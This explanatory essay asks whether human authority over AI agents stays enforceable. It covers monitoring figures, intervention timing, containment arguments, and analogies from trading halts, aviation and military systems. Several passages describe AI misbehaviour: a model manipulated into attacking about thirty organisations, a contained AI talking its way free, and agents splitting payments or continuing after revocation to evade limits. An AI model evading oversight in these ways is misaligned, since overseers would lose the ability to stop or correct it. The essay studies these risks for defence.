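# Can human authority over AI stay enforceable as AI becomes faster, more autonomous and more capable than people?

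## What enforceable authority over an AI system requires

Human authority over an AI system is the recognised right and practical power of people to direct, limit, stop or replace it. An order or limit is enforceable if it takes effect in time even when the system would otherwise act against it. Someone can have the right without the power, or the power without the right. For example, a court may have the right to halt a system but no way to reach the computers that run it, while a technician may be able to cut the electricity without having the right to do so. It is disputed whether people can keep both, because AI systems already act faster than anyone can review, work unattended for increasingly long periods, and may eventually outthink the people in charge of them.

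The dispute became practical as AI agents spread. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions to reach a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. *Who May Command?* (Nguyen, 2026) contrasts agents with systems that only answer questions. A person has time to judge an answer before acting on it, but an agent removes that time by taking the action itself.

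In August 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to company figures reported in *AI is now building AI* (Raj, September 2026). A monitoring program checks every action before it takes effect, usually within seconds. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from that month and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or some 21,000 in all. The company also reported that about 50 cases a week went to a person.

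Unattended runs are also getting longer, though most are still short. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its programming agent, Claude Code, typically worked for about 45 seconds per turn. Turns at the 99.9th percentile had grown from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, and are probably longer by now. The evaluation organisation METR instead measures how long a model's tasks would take a skilled person. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that the model Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours by this measure. That does not show that the model ran alone for 16 hours, but it does show how much work a supervisor may have to check after a single run.

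Autonomy, meaning how much a system decides and does without a person's approval, comes in degrees. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August.

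When a human is "in the loop", the system needs a person's approval for each action. When a human is "on the loop", the system acts unless a person intervenes, so it keeps acting even if the supervisor is asleep, whereas a system that needs approval would stop.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. Authority can fail without either. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can lose control through AI far below superintelligence, and without any AI gaining control itself. The paper defines control broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a society that could no longer feed itself would have lost control, whatever its machines were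 doing. Enforceable authority is narrower and concerns whether people can make a particular system follow a particular order.

### The timing condition

An order to stop is useful only if it lands before the damage is permanent. So this has to be true:

> detection time + decision time + time to carry out the order < time to irreversible harm

Detection time runs from the start of the harmful action until a person or a monitoring program notices it. Decision time runs from then until someone gives the order. The last term on the left is the time it takes to revoke passwords, end processes or shut down machines. These terms correspond to sensing, decision-making and intervention, the three functions in the control loop that Chin and colleagues take from engineering. Each can fail separately, because indicators can lag, decision-makers can be paralysed, and interventions can come at the wrong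 moment. Because the times add up, one slow step is enough to make the response too late, even if the shutdown itself takes a millisecond.

How long operators have before harm becomes irreversible depends more on the action than on the system. Deleting the only copy of a database is irreversible within seconds, whereas deleting one of several copies may never be. Operators can therefore intervene in time either by reacting faster or by using backups and delays to extend the time available. They can also require approval before an action starts. The action then can't cause harm until someone approves it, so a slow review delays the work without making it less safe.

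Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI agents and each takes 10 actions a minute, for a total of 10,000. A reviewer who needs 30 seconds for each action can review two a minute, so reviewing every action would take 5,000 reviewers working at once without a break.

If the company hires 100 reviewers and puts them in the loop, they can approve 200 actions a minute, so the agents run at 2% of their full speed. If it puts them on the loop, the agents run at full speed and the backlog grows by 9,800 actions a minute. After an hour, 588,000 actions are waiting, and reviewers working in order will reach the newest one 49 hours later. Detection alone then takes about two days. The reviewers could keep up by checking a 2% sample, but the other 98% of actions would go unseen.

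A billion decisions in August is about 22,400 a minute. At the same reviewing speed of two decisions a minute, checking them all would occupy about 11,200 people around the clock. Anthropic uses software to sort them instead. Its second monitoring system, which works after the event, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and the 50 or so cases that people see are drawn from those. People have authority over the other decisions only through having decided what the first system blocks. How well this works depends on how many harmful actions that system misses, which can't be determined from the number it blocked.

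Even 5,000 reviewers might not be enough, because steps that each look harmless can cause harm in sequence. Burak Oktenli, who writes on military AI for the Modern War Institute at West Point, makes this point about agents that make hundreds of small, connected decisions a minute, such as where to move, what to scan and what to open. A reviewer who sees one step for 30 seconds cannot tell what the whole sequence will do.

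Even a timely order can fail if it does not reach every copy of the system and every channel through which the system acts. An operator who stops 999 of 1,000 agents has not stopped the task if the last one can finish it. Stopping all of them does not cancel a purchase order that one has already placed with an outside supplier.

The system must also be unable, or unwilling, to block the order. It is unable to if someone else controls the passwords and the power supply, and unwilling to if it has been trained not to. Oktenli thinks training is the weaker protection against an adversary. He cites an intrusion disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers persuaded a model that a hostile task was an authorised defensive exercise and then had it do most of the work against roughly thirty organisations. Nguyen takes the strict view that a system is not under command if it can widen its own permissions,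 conceal its route or carry on after revocation, however many approval screens it has.

Finally, someone has to be willing to give the order. This is easy to overlook because diagrams of oversight show a person at the switch but not the consequences of using it. A duty engineer who must shut down a service that earns revenue, at three in the morning and on an ambiguous warning, may well wait for a second opinion. That hesitation counts as decision time in the timing condition, and it continues indefinitely if nobody dares to act.

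### Wiener, Samuel and the argument from speed

The argument that machines may act too fast for people to control them predates today's AI systems. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), made it in a 1959 lecture, published in *Science* in 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He granted that people might in principle come to understand everything a machine does, but argued that they might understand it too late, just as a car may hit a wall before its driver can react and stop.

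Wiener wrote that human action depends on feedback, so the power to change a machine's course is not enough if people lack the information to know when they should. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which patients' muscles work but they cannot stand because they get no feedback about the position of their muscles. When a machine handles data faster than its makers can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Wiener said explicitly that this problem arises even when machines do not exceed human intelligence.

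He concluded that if people start a process too fast and irrevocable to interrupt, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they want. His example was a bottle factory instructed to maximise productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt making bottles that can't be sold, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

In the same article, Wiener also made an argument about capability. People want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, he wrote, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supported this with an analogy to a Greek philosopher enslaved to a less intelligent Roman, which doesn't prove the claim. His one piece of evidence from machines was that checkers programs that learned from their own games could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play.

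Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the best-known of those programs, replied in *Science* in September 1960. He argued that a machine has no will and that, barring the odd malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are those the programmer specified in advance or subsidiary ones that follow from them. Wiener had already rejected that view in his article as a popular error. In comments on Wiener's work that he sent to a colleague, Samuel (1981) still called the fears "largely unjustified" and accused those who shared them of blaming the computer for human failings. He also listed among the computer's merits a million-fold advantage in speed over the brain.

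Samuel's argument about intentions can be right without refuting the argument from speed. The bottle factory has no will either, and it does exactly what its owner specified. Both men agree that if a machine carries out only what people specified beforehand, people must get the specification right before it runs. They disagree about machines that learn. Samuel held that whatever such a program does still follows from its instructions. Wiener replied, in effect, that this doesn't help a programmer who can no longer foresee the program's moves. The systems of 2026 acquire most of their behaviour in training, so on this point they look more like what Wiener described.

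### Three modern claims

The claim that control must itself run at machine speed is a current form of Wiener's argument from speed. In machine-speed governance, people set rules in advance and software applies them before each action takes effect. Oktenli defends this approach for the armed forces. He argues that any action a system finishes before a human can intervene was in practice taken without authority, because the commander is responsible for the consequences of a decision they never made. He wants a separate program outside the model, which engineers call a permission gate, to allow each action an agent proposes, refuse it or refer it to a person. If authorisation does not arrive in time, the system should abort. Emre Kazim takes a similar position for business in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It’s time for AI to oversee AI* (2026), proposing that one AI system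 watch another while people set the thresholds for escalating and halting. Kazim is co-chief executive of Holistic AI, a firm with a commercial interest in AI governance, but the reviewer arithmetic supports his position.

*Delegation Without Living Governance* (Rohde, 2026) argues that oversight must adapt while an AI system runs, because a rule written in 2024 cannot anticipate what an agent will decide in 2026. This objection to rules made beforehand seems too strong when the rules limit outward actions. A ban on payments above a certain sum works even if nobody predicted why an agent might want to make one. The objection is stronger where many permitted steps add up to harm. But an overseer that adapts at machine speed is also a fast system, so people would face the same timing problem in overseeing it.

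A second claim is that boundaries must become clearer as autonomy grows. An authority boundary is an explicit statement of what a system may do alone, what needs a person's approval and what is forbidden. The boundary can stay vague while a person approves every step and fills the gaps with judgment, but without that person only the written text remains. Nguyen, who heads the Boston Global Forum, holds that any change in an agent's tools, data access, objective, surroundings or degree of autonomy changes its power and needs renewed authorisation. Oktenli adds that the boundary should depend on the stakes. A military system might reposition a sensor by itself, while a strike near protected civilian infrastructure needs a person's explicit consent.

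A clearer instruction is not necessarily complete. The factory owner's instruction was perfectly clear but omitted the one thing that mattered. Nguyen insists that a clear and enforceable boundary does not make the authority behind it legitimate either. For example, a dictatorship whose surveillance system obeys every order has no enforcement problem.

The remaining claim, that no design can guarantee the containment of a superintelligent system, descends from Wiener's philosopher slave. Containment means keeping a system from affecting the world in ways its operators have not allowed. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) reports that research of its day had largely concluded that controlling agents more intelligent than their makers is "difficult if not impossible". It retells the writer Vernor Vinge's example of a prisoner that thinks millions of times faster than its captors and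 gives them helpful advice that also sets it free. Because the guards never see anything to react to, detection time has no limit and a faster switch would not help. Alfonseca and colleagues later gave the claim a mathematical form in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, which *On Controllability of AI* (2020) lists among its references.

All three claims can be true together. Defenders of fast checks and clear boundaries argue that authority requires them, while the claim about containment is that nothing can guarantee it once a system is superintelligent. Checks and boundaries can therefore be necessary without being sufficient. The claims also concern different systems, since the agents that Anthropic's monitor checks today are not superintelligent. A check that stops most harmful actions is still worth having, but how reassuring it is depends on the stakes. A company can tolerate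 a small failure rate in payments it can recover, but nobody could accept the same rate where one failure is permanent and affects everyone.

The containment claim conflicts with the view that fast checks and clear boundaries are sufficient at every level of capability. Nguyen's first red line illustrates the difficulty. He proposes that no AI system may exercise consequential power beyond a mandate that legitimate human authority can revoke immediately. If no design can guarantee that people could revoke a superintelligence's mandate, as the containment claim implies, then the rule, read strictly, seems to forbid giving it such power at all, though Nguyen does not draw that conclusion.

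### Questions for any case

How far human authority over an AI system holds in practice depends on details that general claims leave out. Five questions help identify those details, and Wiener's bottle factory is a simple case to try them on.

- Who held authority? The owner, who had both the right to stop production and the means.
- What limit had that person stated? None. The instruction was to maximise productivity, with no ceiling on stock.
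- What enforced the limit? Nothing could, since there was no limit to enforce. A counter that halted the line at a full warehouse would have done it without anyone watching.
- How did the times compare? Stopping the line might have taken a minute. Detection took six months, and bankruptcy came sooner.
- What would a more capable system change? A program that could also rent warehouses and borrow money would have got past the counter, and the owner would have learned of the trouble later and owed more.

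## Stock trading: limits that machines enforce on machines

Financial exchanges have something like the warehouse counter that Wiener's bottle factory lacked. People choose a number in advance, and a machine stops trading when the market reaches it. US exchanges introduced these rules, called circuit breakers, after the crash of 1987, and the rules first halted trading on 27 October 1997, according to *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (2010), given by the then executive chairman of CME Group, which owns the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Programs now do most of the trading, so the markets offer one of the longest records of governance at machine speed, including its failures.

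### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share indices were already down more than 4% on bad news about European debt when they fell another 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. Staff at two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the fall and reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the summary.

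At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The fund's program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume and ignored price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and began trading them among themselves. That raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In 14 seconds these traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. By then, buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning.

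The Chicago Mercantile Exchange had a limit for this situation. Many traders leave stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. When buyers are scarce, each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. If such a chain would have moved the E-mini by more than 6 points, about half a percent, the exchange's computer stopped matching buyers with sellers for five seconds. Traders could still change and cancel orders during the pause, and enter new ones that named a price.

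The computer paused trading without human approval at 2:45:28, after the price had dropped 12.75 points in about half a second. Trading resumed just above the day's low, and Duffy told the Senate that the price then rose more than 40 points in three minutes.

On the timing condition, the computer had detected the fall, decided and acted before a person could have taken in the new price. The five-second pause was long enough for other trading programs to send buy orders, but too short for a manager to find out what was going on. In *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011), the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee on Emerging Regulatory Issues credited the pause with working, but doubted that five seconds would be enough if real news were driving prices down. One pause might follow another with only programs responding, so the committee asked regulators and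 exchanges to consider a second, longer safeguard.

It is hard to say how much of the recovery the pause caused. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51 while prices rose, so the market did not recover just because the program stopped selling. But the market was still fragile. CFTC staff data in FIA's *CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting Joint Advisory Committee* show that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, while the number of waiting orders stayed much lower than before.

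Individual shares did worse, partly because their limits were easy to bypass. Such a limit needs a chokepoint, a place that every order must pass through before it takes effect. The Chicago exchange was a chokepoint for the E-mini, but US shares trade on many venues. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in the consulting firm Accenture at 2:46:10. According to Duffy, orders then went to venues without an equivalent rule, and at 2:47:54 Accenture traded at one cent. Duffy had an interest in showing that his exchange had coped better, but regulators soon made all venues pause trading in a share at the same time.

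The other problem was that many trading firms had their own automatic pauses. Each pause was a sensible protection for the firm, but together they removed buyers from the market. The firms' staff then had to work out whether the prices were real and whether their trades would stand. CFTC and SEC staff found that some firms switched to manual trading and could trade only some of their usual stocks, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

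After the close, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 p.m. levels. A trade normally binds both sides as soon as it happens. The cancellations extended the time before the harm became irreversible from a fraction of a second to several hours. The exchanges could do this because they had a record of every trade and the authority to undo it.

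### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. For 45 minutes one of its programs traded by mistake, and the firm lost more than $460 million. This account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), part of a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

When Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, a technician missed one and nobody checked. That server still held a function unused since 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched that function on. The function had originally counted the shares it bought and stopped when a customer's order was complete. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function, so it no longer stopped at that point.

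When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., 212 customer orders reached the faulty function. Over the next 45 minutes, it turned them into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 a second. The eventual loss works out to about $10 million for each of those minutes.

Knight could have detected the fault before it caused any harm. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the old function in an error message. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not set them up as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

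After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts. Knight had set a $2 million limit for that account but had not connected it to any system that could block orders. The unwanted positions eventually totalled about $6.65 billion. If they grew at an even rate, they passed $2 million within the first second. The screen staff were watching did not display the limits or send automatic alerts, and it fell behind when volume was high.

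Staff spent most of the 45 minutes diagnosing the problem. They tried to repair the system while it was still connected to the market, and at one point removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers too. The SEC faulted Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The people in charge could see that something was wrong and had the authority to stop trading, but nobody had told them in advance when to do so before investigating the cause.

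Knight's automatic checks were also in the wrong place. They examined orders before these reached the faulty servers. The 212 customer orders were valid at that point, and the millions of bad orders arose later. A control that compared the servers' output with their input could have caught the error. Likewise, checking the instructions an AI agent receives does not replace checking the actions it sends out.

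A rule requiring such checks was already in force. Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm satisfied it, after a review that mostly listed existing controls and confirmed they worked as intended. The $12 million penalty, the first under the rule (SEC, 2013), came more than 14 months after the accident.

### Who sets the limits and what the machine does alone

The US Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the SEC adopted in November 2010, applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. The broker sets credit and capital limits for each customer and for itself. Its software must refuse orders that would exceed those limits, appear to be duplicates, or have an implausible price or size. The broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

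The rule also ended what traders called naked access, in which customers' orders went out under a broker's name without passing through the broker's checks.

EU law is more detailed about who may change a limit. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a person chosen by senior management to authorise a trading program before the firm deploys or substantially updates it. The firm must also set limits beforehand on the number of instruments and venues the program may use, the size of its positions, and the prices, values and numbers of orders it may send.

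The firm's software then blocks orders that break the limits. If the firm still wants to send a blocked order, its risk managers must verify the exception and a designated person must authorise it for that trade only. When a client trades through a broker's connection, only the broker may change the limits on the client's orders.

One of the EU controls closely fits the Knight failure. After a program has repeated a strategy a set number of times, the system must automatically disable it until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The regulation also requires people to monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. At Knight's average rate, a program would make about 7,400 trades in five seconds, so an alert is useful only alongside a control that has already stopped the program.

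The kill function, by contrast, leaves the decision to a person. A firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders on every venue immediately. ESMA (2017), the EU's securities markets authority, considers this essential when an algorithm does not behave as expected. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to have a kill function too. An exchange must be able to cancel a firm's orders if the firm asks and cannot do so itself, if the orders are erroneous duplicates, or if the market operator or the regulator has suspended trading. An instruction to stop can therefore take effect even when the firm's own systems are broken. But neither version reverses completed trades. Knight's orders were being executed almost continuously, so cancelling the rest would have helped little unless someone also stopped the program from sending more.

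The exchanges' own limits apply to the market as a whole. In June 2010 the SEC, the exchanges and FINRA agreed on a trial rule for large companies' shares. If a share's price moved 10% within five minutes, every venue paused trading in it for at least five minutes, and the share's main exchange then held an auction to restart trading. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee on Emerging Regulatory Issues found two drawbacks. A single mistaken trade could set off a pause, which did not prevent the trade itself. The pause also continued even if willing buyers had returned after a few seconds.

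The committee therefore favoured adding price bands, known as limit up-limit down. Trading may continue only at prices within a set distance of the average over the past five minutes. If buyers or sellers return within the band, trading carries on; otherwise it pauses. Exchanges later adopted such a system. A separate circuit breaker halts trading in all US shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, with further triggers at 13% and 20%.

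### The halts of 24 August 2015

These newer rules faced a hard test on Monday, 24 August 2015, when US markets opened after prices had fallen at home and abroad. The most heavily traded fund that follows the S&P 500 fell to 7.8% below its previous close within five minutes of opening, then rose back above its opening price in the next five. More than a fifth of the stocks in the index fell at least 10% during the first 15 minutes.

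The market-wide breaker correctly applied an explicit rule to an out-of-date index figure, so it did not trip even though the fund had fallen by more than the 7% trigger. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces the explanation from the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). The breaker depended on the official index, which used prices from each share's main exchange. By 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38% of the index companies listed there. For the rest, the calculation still used Friday's closing prices, so the official index never showed a fall of more than 5.2%.

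The limits on individual securities, by contrast, triggered repeatedly. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 halts, all in 327 exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds whose shares trade on an exchange. An SEC commissioner cited in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* put halts in such funds at more than 1,000, about 85% of the day's total. Since 85% of 1,278 is about 1,090, the 1,278 probably includes halts in other securities too. Six very large companies fell more than 20% soon after opening, but a pause took effect in only one of them.

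The halts probably did some harm themselves. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other, but they can't do this properly when trading in either has stopped. The SEC's chair reported that some funds sold at sharp discounts to the value of their holdings, so investors who sold at those prices lost money unnecessarily.

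It is less clear how much of this the halts caused. Orders near the market price for these products were already more than 90% below normal at the opening, so some sellers would have done badly even without the halts. Two years later, SEC economists still described a study they had commissioned on how the halts affected linked options and futures as exploratory (SEC, 2017).

Halting all securities at once may work better than halting them one at a time. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group, an industry panel, judged that the market-wide halts had calmed trading "without causing harm". It recommended keeping the trigger levels and the 15-minute pause.

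A chokepoint can also break down. An outage at CME interrupted trading in November 2025. Oklahoma Farm Report's *What Happened When the CME Went Down* (2025) compared the first hour of corn trading after the market reopened with the same hour on the ten previous trading days, and found that prices moved a little more than five times as much. Anyone who sends all of an AI system's actions through one chokepoint should expect it to fail occasionally and decide beforehand whether work then stops or continues unchecked.

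### Where the comparison with AI agents breaks down

An AI agent that trades shares would face the same limits as any other trading program, because the checks apply to the order, regardless of how the program decided on it. EU firms must also test that a trading program "does not behave in an unintended manner", which is much harder to establish for a system that learned its behaviour in training. But if the tests miss something, the limits on price and size still apply.

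Agents that do other kinds of work have a chokepoint only if the operator sets one up. An operator can withhold passwords and network access from the agent and send every action through a permission gate, which would put the operator in a position like the broker's under the Market Access Rule. An agent with an open internet connection is more like a share order in 2010, which could go to another venue. Regulators closed that gap by making every exchange pause together, which they could do because they had authority over all of them. Nobody has comparable authority over every website and computer an agent might reach.

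Trading limits also depend on the harm being something software can count. Some limits on AI agents meet this condition, such as a cap on payments or on the number of files an agent may delete, but many do not. A rule against deceiving customers, for example, has no obvious threshold. Finance has not solved this problem either, and even the most automated markets use slow human review to enforce such rules. Market manipulation often depends on what a trader intended, so instead of a numerical limit, the EU regulation requires surveillance software that can raise alerts by the following trading day, which staff then investigate.

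The largest difference is that neither the fund's selling program nor Knight's old function searched for ways around a limit, whereas a capable AI agent might. If a payment were refused, for example, the agent might split it into many small ones. Trading rules cover that method because they also limit total exposure and orders over a period of time. They work less well against methods that nobody thought of when setting the limits.

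People in finance have reasons to evade limits, and the law deters them with penalties such as the fine Knight paid. A fine may persuade a company to control its AI agents more carefully, but there is little reason to expect it to deter the agents.

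## Aircraft and missile batteries: who commands when the machine is faster

When a person and a machine give opposite orders, someone may have only seconds to decide which to obey. An airline crew faced that choice over Überlingen, a town in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002, and 71 people died. In Iraq in 2003, missile crews had to judge how far to trust a weapon that could fire by itself. Both cases test the claim that it must become clearer who has authority as machines become more autonomous.

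### The collision over Überlingen

A Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo jet with two pilots were flying towards the same point at 36,000 feet. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice the air navigation company had tolerated for years on quiet nights, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau.

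Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that needs no equipment on the ground. Its computer tracks other aircraft by querying their radio transponders and calculates every second how soon each will reach its closest point. At that height, it warns the crew of traffic 48 seconds before that point and calls for a manoeuvre at 35 seconds. The two aircraft's computers coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The pilots have to fly the manoeuvre themselves.

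| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 128 | An automatic alarm goes off at a neighbouring control centre in Karlsruhe |
| 116 | Karlsruhe controllers make the first of eleven failed attempts to phone Zurich |
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS announces "climb" in the Tupolev and "descend" in the 757; the Tupolev's crew begin to descend |
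| 34 | The 757's crew switch off the autopilot and descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order to the Tupolev's crew |
| 13 | The 757's crew report their TCAS descent to Zurich |
| 8 | TCAS announces "increase climb" in the Tupolev |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

On the Tupolev, a copilot with no official duties on that flight pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot flying briefly eased the descent, but the controller's second order interrupted the discussion and the descent steepened. The controller did not know what TCAS had announced, because the automatic link that could have sent its advisories to the ground was not yet active.

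Either order alone might have prevented the collision. The Tupolev lost about 1,100 feet in those last 36 seconds, which would have taken it well below a 757 that stayed level. Instead, both aircraft descended at almost the same rate.

### Which order came first

The rules in force that night differed on whether pilots had to follow TCAS. One text from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation standards, said that pilots must avoid manoeuvring against a TCAS advisory. Another said that nothing in its TCAS procedures should prevent pilots in command from using their "best judgement and full authority". The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, but told pilots to follow TCAS if the two conflicted.

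The Tupolev's flight manual ranked keeping a lookout and following controllers' instructions as the most important ways to avoid a collision, with TCAS as an additional aid. The 757's crew had a clearer rule in their operator's manual, which was never to manoeuvre against a TCAS advisory, and they had practised this in a simulator.

Training guidance at the time gave pilots five seconds to begin responding to an advisory, which left a crew very little time to work out which of several documents applied. BFU investigators listed the contradictory rules among the causes of the accident, along with the controller's late reaction and the night staffing.

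ICAO later rewrote its procedures to set a clearer boundary, giving the machine priority over the human controller. Pilots must now follow a TCAS advisory even if a controller has told them to do the opposite, unless following it would endanger the aircraft.

A clear rule doesn't guarantee that people will follow it. Near Bern in June 2011, two aircraft passed 50 feet apart vertically and 0.6 nautical miles apart horizontally. One crew had first followed TCAS, then gone back to the controller's instructions, according to a summary of the Swiss investigators' report that Squawk7777 (2013) reposted on a pilots' forum.

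A clear boundary can also give authority to the wrong person. The Karlsruhe controllers detected the danger first and had more than two minutes' warning. They could in theory have broadcast on the international emergency frequency, though nobody knows whether either crew was listening to it. But their rules clearly required them to coordinate with the responsible controller before acting outside their own area, and they couldn't reach him, so they had no authority to act.

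### The Patriot batteries in Iraq

Patriot is an American air defence system that shoots down missiles and aircraft in either semi-automatic or automatic mode. The psychologist John Hawley, who began working on the system in the late 1970s, described it for the think tank CNAS (2017) as one of the first US weapons with "lethal autonomy", meaning it can apply lethal force with little direct human oversight.

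During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American fighter, killing three aircrew, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The system had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar and the other as a ballistic missile. Human judgment also failed in a third incident, when an American aircrew attacked a Patriot battery they believed was an enemy one.

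A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, investigated Patriot's performance in the war. Its full report is classified, and the public summary leaves out how many seconds the crews had to decide. According to the summary, the operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That design suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were only nine ballistic missiles to engage, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights.

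A weapon that seldom makes mistakes can still be dangerous when nearly everything in the sky is friendly, because even rare misidentifications can make up a large share of its targets. The batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,500. But they engaged only eleven targets in all, those two aircraft and nine missiles, so 18% of their engagements were against their own side. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called that rate unacceptable.

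SpaceNews summarised the findings as too much autonomy. The Defense Science Board was more guarded, saying there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. It also blamed the radio system that identifies friendly aircraft, which had already performed poorly in many training exercises. Batteries were also poorly connected to other radars, so a crew could be "very much alone". Someone asked to approve a shot under those conditions may have no independent way to check the software's classification.

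The task force recommended more operator oversight and control of major actions, which would require new software, displays and training. It also proposed safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. Because people set these limits beforehand, the corridors can protect an aircraft even if the battery's crew has no time to think.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter issued in November 2012, according to a Congressional Research Service primer (2026). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it at the time. It also requires weapons to be designed so that the people in charge of them can exercise "appropriate levels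 of human judgment" over the use of force.

The phrase does not settle whether a person must approve each shot, since an officer exercises judgment both by switching a battery to automatic mode and by approving a single launch. There is a case for leaving this open, because the same policy covers weapons that have seconds to react and weapons that can wait for hours. But the directive is too general to guide a crew in a particular fight, so the rules for each weapon have to set more specific limits.

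The directive does contain firmer requirements. In a letter to the defence secretary, US senator Gallego (2026) described procedures that ensure weapons work as intended, stay within geographic limits and allow for termination. When the Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023, one of its officials, Michael Horowitz, told Breaking Defense that this was "not a major policy change" and that the text did not prohibit any particular weapon.

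On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains. The update must ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, according to Small Wars Journal. Gallego worried that a rushed revision might shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

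The deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision by early December, though it may have completed one privately. It had approved a new targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that the doctrine describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions (a human in the loop) to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (a human on the loop).

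The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", which leaves open what counts as critical.

It is also unclear how much should count as the weapon system. CSIS argues that it should include the whole kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Otherwise, if software chose the target and a person fired the missile after a glance at the screen, no single piece of equipment would meet the definition of autonomous.

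### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the question of who sets the boundary became a public dispute. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy that would require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

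In February and March, the Pentagon took what Arms Control Today calls unprecedented coercive action against Anthropic. It named the company a supply chain risk, The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports. A federal judge later temporarily blocked that designation and a directive that had stopped government agencies from using Anthropic's products, according to a CBS News report relayed in Hoodline's *Trump Fast Tracks Military AI, Vows It Will Not Trample Rights* (2026).

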